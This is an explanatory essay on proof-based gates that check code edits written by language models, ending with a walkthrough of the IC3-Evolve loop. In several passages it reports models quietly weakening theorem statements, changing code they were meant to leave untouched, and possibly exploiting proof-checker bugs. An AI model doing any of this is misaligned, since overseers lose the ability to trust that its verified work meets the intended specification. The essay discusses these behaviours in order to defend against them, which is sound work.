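# Formal validation gates for code edits proposed by language models

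## What it means to put a proof check between a model and a program

A formal validation gate is a mechanical check that an edit to a program must pass before it becomes part of the program. When a large language model writes the edit, the gate is a separate program that the model cannot alter. It accepts the edit only if given evidence it can verify itself, such as a proof or a recorded failure that it can replay.

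The usual alternative to a proof check is code review, in which a colleague reads the change before it goes in. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that this used to work because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior ones could write it. Coding agents have reversed that. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, over about a year, the average submitted change grew by 106% in lines of code and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now sends reviewers roughly three times as much code. Using AI to review the extra code has not obviously helped. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up. This is only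 a correlation, and the teams with the worst backlogs may be the ones that turn to AI review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a smaller survey, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones.

A wrong edit can look right, so faster reading would not be enough. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, asked GPT-4 for a Python function that appends a file name to the folder /home/user/documents/. The model's code worked for ordinary names. But two dots in a file path mean "one folder up", so the name ../../etc/passwd leads out of the folder the function was supposed to stay in. A tester who tries only ordinary names will miss the fault.

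### Why checking can be easier than finding

A gate makes the author's reliability matter much less. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, describe the move as a transfer of trust, from a complex program that nobody has verified to a simple one that somebody has. The transfer pays only if checking the evidence costs less than redoing the work, and a small logical formula shows how that can happen:

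(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or z) and (not y or not z)

Each of the three variables is either true or false, and the task is to choose values that make every bracket true. Only one of the eight combinations works: x true, y false, z true. Finding it takes search or reasoning, but checking it only takes reading the four brackets and confirming that each has a true part. With a hundred variables there are about 10^30 combinations. Good solvers avoid trying most of them but can still run for a very long time, while the check is still a single pass over the formula.

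A negative answer needs a different kind of evidence, because no single combination can show that none works. Adding a fifth bracket, (not x or not z), rules out every combination, as a short argument shows. If y were true, the third and fourth brackets would require z to be both true and false, so y is false. The first bracket then makes x true, the second makes z true, and the fifth makes z false, which is a contradiction. A machine can check each of these steps without having to find them itself. Many solvers write out such proofs in a standard format, as Namjoshi and Zuck note, though for some formulas the proof may be enormously long. Checking is easy relative to the length of the proof, but a long enough proof is still impractical to check.

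Whether finding solutions is harder in general than checking them is the P versus NP problem, which asks if a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but the question was still publicly open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on it. The correctness of a gate's check does not depend on the answer, though a fast way to find solutions would reduce the work the check saves.

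### The basic terms

Namjoshi and Zuck work through the example of sorting a list in detail. The program receives a list and must return the same elements in nondecreasing order. Checking the order takes one pass. Checking that the elements are the same is about as hard as sorting, unless the program also reports where each element came from. Given (5, 2, 9), it returns (2, 5, 9) with the positions (2, 1, 3), meaning that the first element of the output was second in the input, and so on. The checker looks up each position, compares the values, and ticks the position off so that none appears twice. Without this last step, a faulty program could return (2, 2, 2) with the positions (2, 2, 2), and every comparison would succeed.

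| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A precise statement of what a program must do or must never do | The output is in order and has exactly the input's elements |
| Sound edit | An edit after which the program still satisfies the stated specification | A faster sorting method that still sorts every list |
| Proof | A chain of steps, each of which a fixed rule permits, ending in the statement at issue | The argument that the five-bracket formula has no solution |
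| Certificate | Data that a program emits with an answer so that an independent checker can confirm the answer | The positions (2, 1, 3) |
| Witness | A certificate that something can happen | The values that make the four-bracket formula true |
| Counterexample | A witness that a program violates its specification | The file name ../../etc/passwd |
| Checker | The program, outside the model's reach, that accepts or rejects the evidence | The procedure that looks up positions and ticks them off |
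| Trusted base | Everything that must be right for the verdict to mean what it says | The checker, the written specification and the compiler |

A checker is sound if, whenever it accepts an input x, an output y and evidence w, y is a correct output for x under the specification. The definition doesn't limit how often the checker may reject, so a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the output was wrong. For example, a program may have sorted a list correctly but given the wrong positions as evidence.

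The trusted base cannot be eliminated entirely. Namjoshi and Zuck verified their sorting checker with a proof tool, but that tool is also software, and they concede that a fully trustworthy core is hard to imagine. In practice, they suggest running the same evidence through several independent checkers.

### Proof assistants and program verifiers

The positions (2, 1, 3) show that the result is correct for one list, but not for any other. A guarantee for every input requires a proof about the code, and two kinds of tools check such proofs. In the first kind, proof assistants, people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small core called the kernel checks every step. Rocq, known until recently as Coq, dates from 1984. Lean is newer and is also a programming language, so code and the theorems about it can be in the same file. In an interview with Lorica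 (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains that users have to trust only the kernel and can export proofs to other checkers. The second kind, automatic program verifiers, requires less writing. In Dafny, which has its own language, or Verus, which works on Rust programs, the programmer annotates each function with what it requires and what it guarantees, and each loop with a fact that stays true on every iteration (a loop invariant). The tool translates the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. This leaves users with more software to trust, because the solver's result is usually accepted without a separate proof that a small kernel could check.

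### Certifying algorithms, proof-carrying code and translation validation

People have long checked results instead of trusting their source. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the practice to al-Kharizmi's partial check for multiplication and, in computing, credits Blum and Kannan's work on programs that check their own results. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate, also called a witness, with each answer. The paper's first example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The program returns the colouring if there is one, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. A user can check the answer from the loop without knowing why every uncolourable network contains one, or how the program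 found it. A bug in the planarity-testing module of LEDA, a library of algorithms, persuaded Mehlhorn and Näher to make certificates a design principle.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the idea to programs themselves in 1997. It lets an operating system safely run code from an untrusted source inside its own memory. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the code reads only certain memory locations, and the supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The owner's checker computes from the delivered code a formula that, if true, guarantees compliance, then confirms that the proof establishes that formula. Tampering therefore either makes the check fail or leaves the code safe. A basic version of the proof-checking routine fits in a couple of pages. Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Because these were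 written in hand-tuned assembly language, they ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language then in common use. The proof guaranteed only that a filter obeyed the safety policy, so a safe filter could still select the wrong packets.

A year later, in *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman considered compilers, which translate source code into a form closer to the machine. Proving a compiler correct is very laborious, and any revision means redoing the proof, so developers tend to leave a proved compiler unchanged. Pnueli and his colleagues proposed checking each translation instead, which lets developers change the compiler as often as they like. After every run, an analyser compares the source program with the compiler's output. It produces either a proof that the output correctly implements the source, which a very simple checker then examines,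 or a counterexample in which the two behave differently.

Making a compiler transformation emit a certificate for each run can take much less work than proving the transformation correct. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line transformation whose full correctness proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. Making the same kind of transformation emit certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The certificates give a narrower guarantee, since they cover only the programs that someone has compiled and leave the transformation itself unproved.

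The evidence in these schemes may be about a single answer, the behaviour of a piece of code, or the relation between two programs. The guarantees that a gate for edits can offer differ in the same way.

### What language models added

For most of this history, proofs were hard to produce. Necula expected finding loop invariants to be hard in general, and doubted that his way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. People did prove some large systems correct, but it took great effort. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher.

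Language models produce edits and proofs easily but unreliably. Kamran and colleagues treat the model as Necula's untrusted producer and Dafny as the checker. On the file-path task, GPT-4 succeeded on its first attempt by writing a function that requires callers to supply names free of the dangerous patterns. This shows that the arrangement can work, but one task with a model now long out of date is little evidence of how often it does. The 2026 essay gives a better idea of scale. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 proved a compiler transformation correct in Rocq in about four days and 7,800 lines, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The essay's author wrote none of the proof code, but the model started from that earlier proof and needed guidance in plain language when it got stuck.

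By November 2026, models were producing proofs far too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. This is a good record for certified results, but it covers a short period. Aaronson also pointed out that bugs in Lean's kernel have in the past allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses.

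With a sound checker, a model's failed proofs waste computing time but do no other harm. The danger is that the checker takes the theorem statement as given. According to the write-up of the Rocq experiment, models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and the kernel then accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. A model that can rewrite the specification can therefore change the standard its own work is checked against.

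The gate sits inside a loop. A model proposes a change to the currently accepted version of the program (the champion), producing a rival version (the challenger). The checker evaluates the challenger's evidence and rejects the challenger if any evidence is missing or wrong. If the challenger passes, ordinary benchmarks measure whether it is better than the champion, and it replaces the champion only if it is. *IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to a program for verifying hardware designs.

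## Choosing what the gate must guarantee

Before this loop can run, someone has to choose which statement the checker will check. The main options are a run certificate check, an equivalence proof and a specification proof. Below, P is the champion, P′ is the challenger, and P(x) is the output of P on input x.

A run certificate check treats P′ as a certifying algorithm, in the sense of Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues' *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (2011). For each input i in a finite set B, a checker C examines the answer y and the certificate w:

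for every i in B: C accepts (i, y, w), where (y, w) = P′(i)

If C is sound, P′ answered correctly on every input in B, though not necessarily on any other.

An equivalence proof compares the edited program with the old one:

for every permitted x: P′(x) = P(x)

When a gate compares an edit with the old version of the program, the old version serves as the specification, faults included, but someone still has to decide which inputs are permitted and which outputs must match. In *sail-x86*, Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to shorten blocks of handwritten assembly code from seven widely used programs, and used a solver to compare the values each version left behind. The solver refuted 41 proposals. In 39 of them, the model had deleted an instruction that changes the stack pointer, a register that the rest of the block never reads but later code needs. If the comparison had left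 out that register, most of the 39 would probably have passed.

Equality can also be too strict. In C, adding two signed integers whose sum does not fit has undefined behaviour, which means that the language standard allows anything to happen. A new version that stops with an error in that case is no worse than the old one, but it may not be equal to it. The weaker relation, refinement, allows for this:

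for every permitted x: every behaviour of P′ on x is also a behaviour of P on x

In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) use refinement to check translations from C to Rust. They proved 120 translations correct for which an earlier tool, VERT, had reported counterexamples. VERT reported 32 of these because it required equal outputs.

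A specification proof compares the program with its specification, which has two parts. The precondition Pre(x) describes the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition Post(x, y) describes which outputs y are acceptable for x:

for every x: Pre(x) implies Post(x, P′(x))

If P already has such a proof, and the permitted inputs include every input that satisfies Pre, an equivalence proof is enough to establish the same guarantee for P′.

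| Guarantee | What it covers | What someone must write first | Cost | Edits it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run certificate check | Answers on the inputs in B | A checker, the inputs, and code that emits certificates | One check per run | New search strategies, where answers are hard to find but easy to check |
| Equivalence proof | All permitted inputs, relative to the old program | The permitted inputs and the outputs that count | Seconds for a small refactoring, hours for a few hundred lines | Refactoring, optimisation, translation |
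| Specification proof | All inputs that satisfy Pre, relative to the specification | Pre and Post, and usually loop invariants | From hours to many person-years, depending on how much Post demands | New features, repairs and anything else that should change behaviour |

The range for equivalence proofs comes from very different tasks. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) reports times of about two seconds for small examples and four for real-world ones, once the tool has a stored translation of the code. Kim and colleagues' proofs relate programs in two different languages. For C programs averaging 13 lines, the proofs took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Proofs for the two public functions of a 312-line image library took 12.6 and 7 hours.

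### One edit under all three checks

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range, from index lo to index hi. Suppose the current program computes the middle as lo + (hi - lo)/2, and a model proposes simplifying this to (lo + hi)/2. The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic for non-negative indices, but a 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. With lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the sum is 3,500,000,000. In Java it wraps around to −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648, where the right answer is 1,750,000,000. Using this negative number as an array index then stops the program with an exception.

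Human programmers have made this mistake too. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that his own binary search for Java's standard library contained it for about nine years. The version in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had the same mistake, although Bentley had proved it correct and tested it. The proof assumed that the faulty line computes an average, which is true only if integers have no size limit.

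The run certificate check needs no certificate here because the answer m is simple enough to check directly. The checker computes lo + hi − 2m and accepts m if the result is 0 or 1. On the pairs (0, 9), (3, 8) and (10, 10), the edited program returns 4, 5 and 10, and passes. With 64-bit arithmetic, the result on the large pair is 4,294,967,296, so the checker rejects m. A 32-bit checker would wrap around as the program does, get 0, and accept.

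The result therefore depends on B. About half of all pairs with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi overflow, so twenty pairs drawn uniformly at random from the whole range would miss the fault about once in a million tries. But if the pairs come from searches of arrays with fewer than a billion elements, none of them will expose it. Testing every pair would be conclusive, but there are about 2.3 × 10^18 of them, which would take 73 years at a billion a second. Exhaustive testing is practical for smaller input ranges. In one of Ueyama and Shinagawa's examples, the model replaced a routine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and divides by 255 with a common idiom for the same division. The idiom rounds to the nearest whole number where the original rounds down, so 128 and 1 give 1 instead of 0. The solver found this difference, but running all 65,536 pairs would also have found it.

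Larger test suites do not necessarily contain better inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six models simplify or speed up Python programs, then compared each program's old and new versions on one or two thousand generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19 to 35% of the rewrites changed some output, and simplifying was about as risky as optimising. The existing tests missed about a fifth of the faulty rewrites, and did no better on the dataset with 21 tests per program than on those with three or eight. The models, which include GPT-4o, are old. Newer ones probably break fewer programs, but the test suites would be the same.

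An equivalence check uses a solver to search for a permitted pair on which the two expressions differ. If the permitted pairs are all those with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the solver finds such a pair and the gate rejects the edit. If hi must also be below 2^30, the sum never overflows, the proof succeeds, and the edit is sound under that limit. Someone then has to make sure that no caller exceeds it.

The opposite edit, from (lo + hi)/2 to lo + (hi - lo)/2, fixes the overflow. In Java, an equivalence check rejects this repair because the outputs differ wherever the old sum overflowed. A gate could instead require equal outputs where lo + hi does not overflow and a correct midpoint where it does. In C, a refinement check accepts the repair and rejects the "simplification", because the overflow is undefined and any behaviour refines it. This result depends on the stage at which the tool compares the programs.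 Kim and colleagues compare programs after a compiler has translated them into an intermediate language, where some of C's undefined overflows have become ordinary wraparound. This accounts for 20 of the 23 false counterexamples they found.

For a specification proof, Pre could be 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and Post could require lo + hi − 2m to be 0 or 1. The formula would use integers of unlimited size, and the program would use 32-bit integers. The proof fails for the edit. It would fail even with the weaker postcondition lo ≤ m ≤ hi, because m is negative when lo + hi overflows. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, reports the possible overflow in (lo + hi)/2 but reports none in the original expression.

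### Who writes the specification, and who may change it

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that a model can draft a specification, but only the user can confirm that it is the right one. Asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might return 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if the user wanted every repeated number gone, 1, 3, 4. Either version could come with a valid proof. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, lets users settle such questions without reading formulas. It looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the approach seems sensible wherever the person who knows what the program should do can't read Dafny.

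Models that can see the code tend to write specifications that describe what it already does. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for programs that contained faults. The specifications that wrongly let a program pass had more often copied the fault than been too weak. For two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini produced 38 that copied the fault and 25 that were too weak. A model looking at the edited midpoint function might well write that the result equals (lo + hi)/2 in 32-bit arithmetic, which the faulty code satisfies, so it is safer to settle the specification before the edit exists.

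A team can also test a specification before relying on it. *VerusEval* (2026) does this with correct input-output pairs, valid inputs with wrong outputs, and invalid inputs. For the midpoint, the specification should accept 5 for the pair (2, 8), reject 8 for the same pair, and exclude the pair (8, 2). The weaker postcondition lo ≤ m ≤ hi accepts 8, so this test would show that it is too weak. *SWE-Proof* (2026) likewise checks whether specifications are too strong or too weak before using them.

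Assumptions about the program's surroundings need the same care. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, list what someone must decide before proving anything about a queue that several threads share, including whether memory allocation can fail. In two of the three genuine counterexamples in Kim and colleagues' study, the C program returned a null pointer when memory ran out, while the Rust translation stopped with an error. If the specification assumed that allocation always succeeds, both translations would count as correct.

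Once the specification is settled, the model that writes the edits should have no way to change it. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) freezes each specification after a human and separate reviewing agents have examined it. The environment then blocks the implementing agent from writing to the file. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report this with evidence but cannot edit the specification. Philipp notes that freezing a specification protects it from tampering but does not make it correct.

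The same applies to code that the model is supposed to leave alone. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model had only to add loop invariants to a program, but it also changed the starting value of b from a + 1 to a and supplied an invariant for the altered program. DafnyPro compares the code before and after to catch such changes. For *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two authors checked each output by hand for changes to the program or to the conditions that the model was meant to prove. A gate that runs thousands of times needs an automatic comparison like DafnyPro's.

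### Partial and full specifications

A specification does not have to describe everything a program does. *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* describes five levels for SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. Stone, the lowest, requires only that the code stay within the SPARK language. Bronze adds correct initialisation and data flow, Silver adds the absence of run-time errors, and Gold adds proofs of key properties. Platinum requires full functional correctness. Each higher level takes more work and brings more benefit.

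The faulty midpoint would fail at Silver, since overflow is a run-time error, but a binary search that always reports "not found" would pass. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) gives a similar example, in which a program satisfies a shop's rule that stock must never become negative by refusing every order. Partial properties are worth proving, but each one leaves any behavior it doesn't cover unchecked.

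Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports on a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK. The proofs cover full functional correctness for the standard hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, whose mathematics is simple enough to model. For every post-quantum scheme and protocol stack, they show only that run-time errors cannot occur. In one of those schemes, FrodoKEM, a routine always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. All the run-time proofs succeeded, and the fault was discovered when the larger versions failed published test cases.

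The weaker guarantee took little human time, though. FrodoKEM needed about six hours of human supervision, versus about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work. Full correctness can take far more effort, as it did for the seL4 kernel. For an edit that should not change behaviour, an equivalence proof avoids much of this work because it covers everything the old program did without anyone having to specify it.

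### Unknown results

In Ueyama and Shinagawa's experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed 789 shorter versions. The solver proved that 714 were equivalent to the originals and showed that 41 were not. Five did not assemble, and the other 29 remained unresolved because a step of the check exceeded its 60-second limit.

A timeout is not evidence for or against an edit's correctness. *Quokka* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 timeouts, some of which occurred even though the model had proposed a loop invariant that was correct and trivial to prove, such as c == y. One of Ueyama and Shinagawa's unresolved cases involves multiplication in an encryption routine, which is notoriously hard for solvers whether or not the two versions agree. Kim and colleagues' tool failed on seven translations, each time because the program used a feature the tool did not support.

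The gate must nevertheless reject all such edits. If it accepted them, an accepted edit would no longer be sure to have a proof, and a model rewarded for acceptance could learn to write code that the solver cannot analyse. Rejecting an edit loses only a possible improvement, since the champion stays in place. In Ueyama and Shinagawa's experiment, that would have been at most 29 proposals, under 4%. The team can try again with a longer limit or a simpler edit.

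Recording why an edit failed is useful because a counterexample, unlike a timeout, gives the language model something to fix. *ModelEquivBench* (2026), which compares optimisation models, labels timeouts separately and keeps any results it has already established about other properties. A counterexample still needs replaying on the real program, since 23 of the 26 in Kim and colleagues' study were false alarms.

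Proofs with gaps belong in the unknown category too. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026), models could leave steps unproved if they marked them as assumptions, and some accepted proofs consisted mostly of assumptions. Allowing such gaps is useful for measuring how well models reason, but a gate should reject a proof that has them until someone has established every assumption.

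### Properties that need a separate statement

None of the formulas above limits running time. Under the weaker postcondition lo ≤ m ≤ hi, a midpoint function could always return lo. The search would still give correct answers, but on a billion elements it could take a billion steps instead of about thirty. Teams usually check speed with benchmarks, but they could also specify a maximum number of steps and prove that the program stays within it.

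Secrecy needs a different kind of formula, because it concerns what an attacker could learn by comparing runs:

for every public input p and all secrets s and t: Obs(P′, p, s) = Obs(P′, p, t)

Here Obs is everything the attacker can observe. If it includes only the output, a program can satisfy the formula and still reveal a key through its running time. Philipp's SPARK project therefore tested running times with two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and made the result a pass-or-fail condition. Philipp counts this as validation, since the tools can miss a leak that their tests do not trigger.

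Some properties are easy to state, but people overlook them. In the same project, an agent writing an SSH connection put two fields in the wrong order when deriving the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange with OpenSSH, but the first encrypted message failed because the two sides had different keys. A specification could have included the order of the fields. Philipp also wanted the project's chat client to have a smooth interface that looked acceptable, which is much harder to express as a formula.

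## A complete loop, step by step: IC3-Evolve

IC3-Evolve (Miao et al., April 2026) relies only on run certificate checks. A language model edits a hardware model checker to make it faster. This program takes a circuit design and a rule the circuit must never break, and determines whether any sequence of inputs can break the rule. Two older tools, which the language model does not edit, check the answers each new version gives. An earlier system, SATLUTION, ran a similar loop on SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

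### What IC3 returns

The model checker in question uses an algorithm called IC3, which has evidence for both of its possible answers. A circuit's state is the content of its memory at one moment. The formula I picks out the states in which the circuit can start, and T relates each state to those that can follow it. P, which stood for the champion in the formulas above, is from here on the safety property, true of every acceptable state. If some sequence of steps leads from a starting state to a state that violates P, IC3 answers UNSAFE and returns the sequence, called a trace. Otherwise it answers SAFE and returns an inductive invariant, which is a formula Inv that meets three conditions:

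I ⇒ Inv

Inv and T ⇒ Inv′

Inv ⇒ P

The arrow means "implies", and Inv′ is Inv applied to the next state. So Inv is true at the start, no step leads from a state where it is true to one where it is false, and it is false in every bad state. The circuit can therefore never reach a bad state. Each condition involves at most one step, so a checker can test it without following the circuit through long runs.

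Suppose a counter x holds a number from 0 to 7. It starts at 0, and each step adds 2 and wraps around after 7, so that x′ = x + 2 mod 8. The property P is that x is not 5. Here are four candidates for Inv:

| Candidate | True at the start? | Preserved by every step? | Excludes 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is not 5 | Yes | No, 3 leads to 5 | Yes |
| x is neither 3 nor 5 | Yes | No, 1 leads to 3 | Yes |
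| x is even | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x is at most 7 | Yes | Yes | No |

The property is true, since x only takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, but it is not the required kind of invariant. "x is not 5" allows x to be 3, and 3 leads to 5. *Understanding IC3*, by IC3's inventor, Bradley, calls such a state a counterexample to induction. After 3 is ruled out, 1 must be ruled out because it leads to 3, and then 7 because it leads to 1. Only the even numbers are then left, and the proof succeeds.

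A circuit with a few hundred bits of memory has far too many states for this, so IC3 tries to exclude many at once. In binary, 3 is 011, and the statement "the bits are not 011" excludes only that state. IC3 leaves bits out of the statement one at a time, and keeps the shorter version if it is still true at the start and after the next step. For the counter, it ends up with "the last bit is not 1", which means the value is even.

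A statement IC3 learns in this way is called a lemma, and it may not hold forever. IC3 keeps a series of formulas called frames. Frame i is true of every state the circuit can reach within i steps, and usually of some it cannot reach. For example, "x is at most 2" would be a correct lemma for frame 1, even though x becomes 4 on the next step. IC3 periodically tries to push lemmas into the next frame. When two neighbouring frames are the same, no step leads out of them, and IC3 has its invariant.

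Much of the code in IC3 decides which state to rule out next, how many bits to try leaving out, and which lemmas to push. Miao and colleagues point out that these choices don't affect correctness, provided that a SAT solver has confirmed every lemma and the program answers SAFE only when two frames match. The choices do greatly affect speed, and tuning them by hand is slow because a change that helps with one family of circuits often hurts with another. A language model can try many such changes, but it may also silently break one of the two conditions for correctness.

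*Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model while IC3 runs. The model suggests lemmas during the search, and a solver checks each one before it enters a frame. In the paper's opening example, two copies of a controller must finish at the same moment. Ordinary IC3 learned a fact about one bit of one copy that stopped being true later in the run. The language model read the circuit's source code and correctly proposed that the two copies are always in the same state. The system solved 10 of 14 problems within an hour, including four that none of the three model checkers in the comparison solved. A bad suggestion does little harm because the solver checks every lemma, but every new proof requires running a language model. IC3-Evolve needs the language model only during development, so the finished program runs without it, but a bad edit that got through would affect every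 later run.

### The program and the language model

IC3-Evolve starts from IC3ref, which uses the MiniSat SAT solver. In *IC3 reference implementation*, Bradley (2013) describes IC3ref as short, simple and fairly competitive, and invites people to tune and extend it. The documentation lists no option for writing out an invariant, so Miao and colleagues presumably added one, since the gate needs an invariant to check a SAFE answer.

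GPT-5-Codex writes the edits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 for coding, trained among other things to run tests repeatedly until they pass. This training is useful for programming, but it is also a good reason to keep the tests where the model can't change them. GPT-5-Codex was released in September 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) introduced a more capable successor that December, four months before the IC3-Evolve paper. Current models would probably propose better edits, so the speed gains below are weak evidence of what the method could achieve now.

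### One iteration

An iteration begins with the choice of a slot, a part of the program that the language model may edit. Four slots correspond to routines in IC3, and a fifth allows small changes across several of them.

| Slot | What the code does | What an edit might change |
|---|---|---|
| Proof obligations | Keeps the list of states that IC3 still has to rule out | Which state comes next, and when to set a difficult one aside |
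| Predecessor generalisation | Widens a state that leads to trouble into a larger group of such states | How much effort to spend on widening |
| Inductive generalisation | Shortens a lemma so that it excludes more states | Which bits to try leaving out, and how many |
| Push propagation | Moves lemmas into later frames | Which lemmas to try, and in what order |

The framework assembles a prompt from the code in the slot, notes and papers about that routine, and the diagnosis from the previous iteration. One instance of GPT-5-Codex, the programmer, then makes a single small change, which the prompt limits to 80 added lines and three files. The programmer must not touch MiniSat, the tests, or the library that reads circuit files, and it must keep the program's exit codes, 0 for SAFE and 1 for UNSAFE. It also writes a file called Hypothesis.json, which names the slot and the expected effect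 of the change, and supplies a fallback plan in case the change proves invalid. The prompt encourages it to add counters to the program so that the next stage can check whether the expected effect occurred.

All these limits are instructions to a language model. Miao and colleagues don't describe any script that counts the added lines or compares the protected folders before and after an edit, though either check would be easy to write.

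If the patched program then compiles, it runs on 100 circuits with a limit of 1,800 seconds each, and it must supply evidence for every circuit it solves in time. For an UNSAFE answer, the evidence is a trace, which a circuit simulator called AIGSIM replays from the start to confirm that it reaches a bad state. If the property of the toy counter were "x is not 6", AIGSIM would step through 0, 2, 4 and 6. For a SAFE answer, the evidence is an invariant, which goes to a checker called CERTIFAIGER.

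Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, explain how CERTIFAIGER worked in the 2024 competition, the first to make certificates compulsory. The model checker hands over a second circuit, the witness circuit, with a property of its own. A SAT solver then runs five checks:

- Every starting state of the original circuit corresponds to a starting state of the witness circuit.
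- Every step of the original corresponds to a step of the witness circuit.
- The new property implies the original one.
- The new property is true at the start.
- Every step of the witness circuit preserves the new property.

Another quick test rules out circular definitions among the starting values. For the toy counter, the witness circuit could be the same counter with the property "x is even". The first two checks are then trivial, and the other three are the conditions on Inv. The more general format also works for model checkers that transform a circuit before analysing it, since their proof is about the transformed version.

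Validating every certificate added only 34% to the time that rIC3, which won in 2024, spent on the 248 circuits it solved. Replaying traces accounted for 2% of that extra time.

A single missing file, failed check or inconsistent exit code rejects the challenger, however fast it is. A timeout does not. The challenger has given no answer on that circuit, so there is nothing to verify, and it pays in its score instead. The score is PAR2, the average running time with each timeout counted as twice the limit. For 100 circuits and n timeouts, this is:

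PAR2 = (total seconds on solved circuits + 3,600 × n) / 100

To replace the champion, a challenger must also improve this score without unacceptable regressions.

A second instance of GPT-5-Codex, the evaluator, examines the patch, the logs and the measurements. It judges whether the programmer's hypothesis was right, looks for whatever is slowing the program down, and returns a list of suggested moves. Each move names a slot and a direction, and carries the evaluator's own estimates of confidence, risk and cost. A search policy called Compass & Jump ranks the moves using fixed weights:

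score = w₁ × confidence − w₂ × risk − w₃ × cost

In Compass mode, the policy opens only the slot of the best move, or sometimes a safer one if recent results have been erratic. In Jump mode, it takes the best moves from two or three slots and opens all of those slots, because some changes may only help when made together. The chance of a jump falls while the program keeps improving and rises when it stops. The framework used Compass & Jump only in the second half of the 200 iterations. In the first 100, it stayed with one slot until several attempts in a row brought no improvement, then moved to the next.

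Benchmarking takes the most time. Based on its score, the starting program needs nearly 17 hours to run on the 100 circuits one at a time, and spends three quarters of that time on circuits it never solves. Two hundred such evaluations would take about 140 days, so anyone repeating the experiment needs many processors or a smaller set of circuits.

### Which decisions a language model makes

Miao and colleagues are not entirely clear about who applies the promotion rule. They write that the framework does it. They also write that the evaluator carries out the validation and benchmarking, and the evaluator's prompt asks it to return ACCEPT, REVERT or RETRY, the last for inconclusive results and patches with no measurable effect. The likeliest division of labour is this:

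| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the slot | A script, from the evaluator's suggested moves |
| Writing the patch and the hypothesis | The programmer model |
| Replaying traces and checking invariants | AIGSIM and CERTIFAIGER |
| Building, running and computing PAR2 | Probably scripts, which the evaluator may start |
| Returning ACCEPT, REVERT or RETRY | The evaluator model |
| Promoting the challenger or restoring the champion | The framework, perhaps simply following the evaluator |
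| Diagnosing the result and suggesting moves | The evaluator model |

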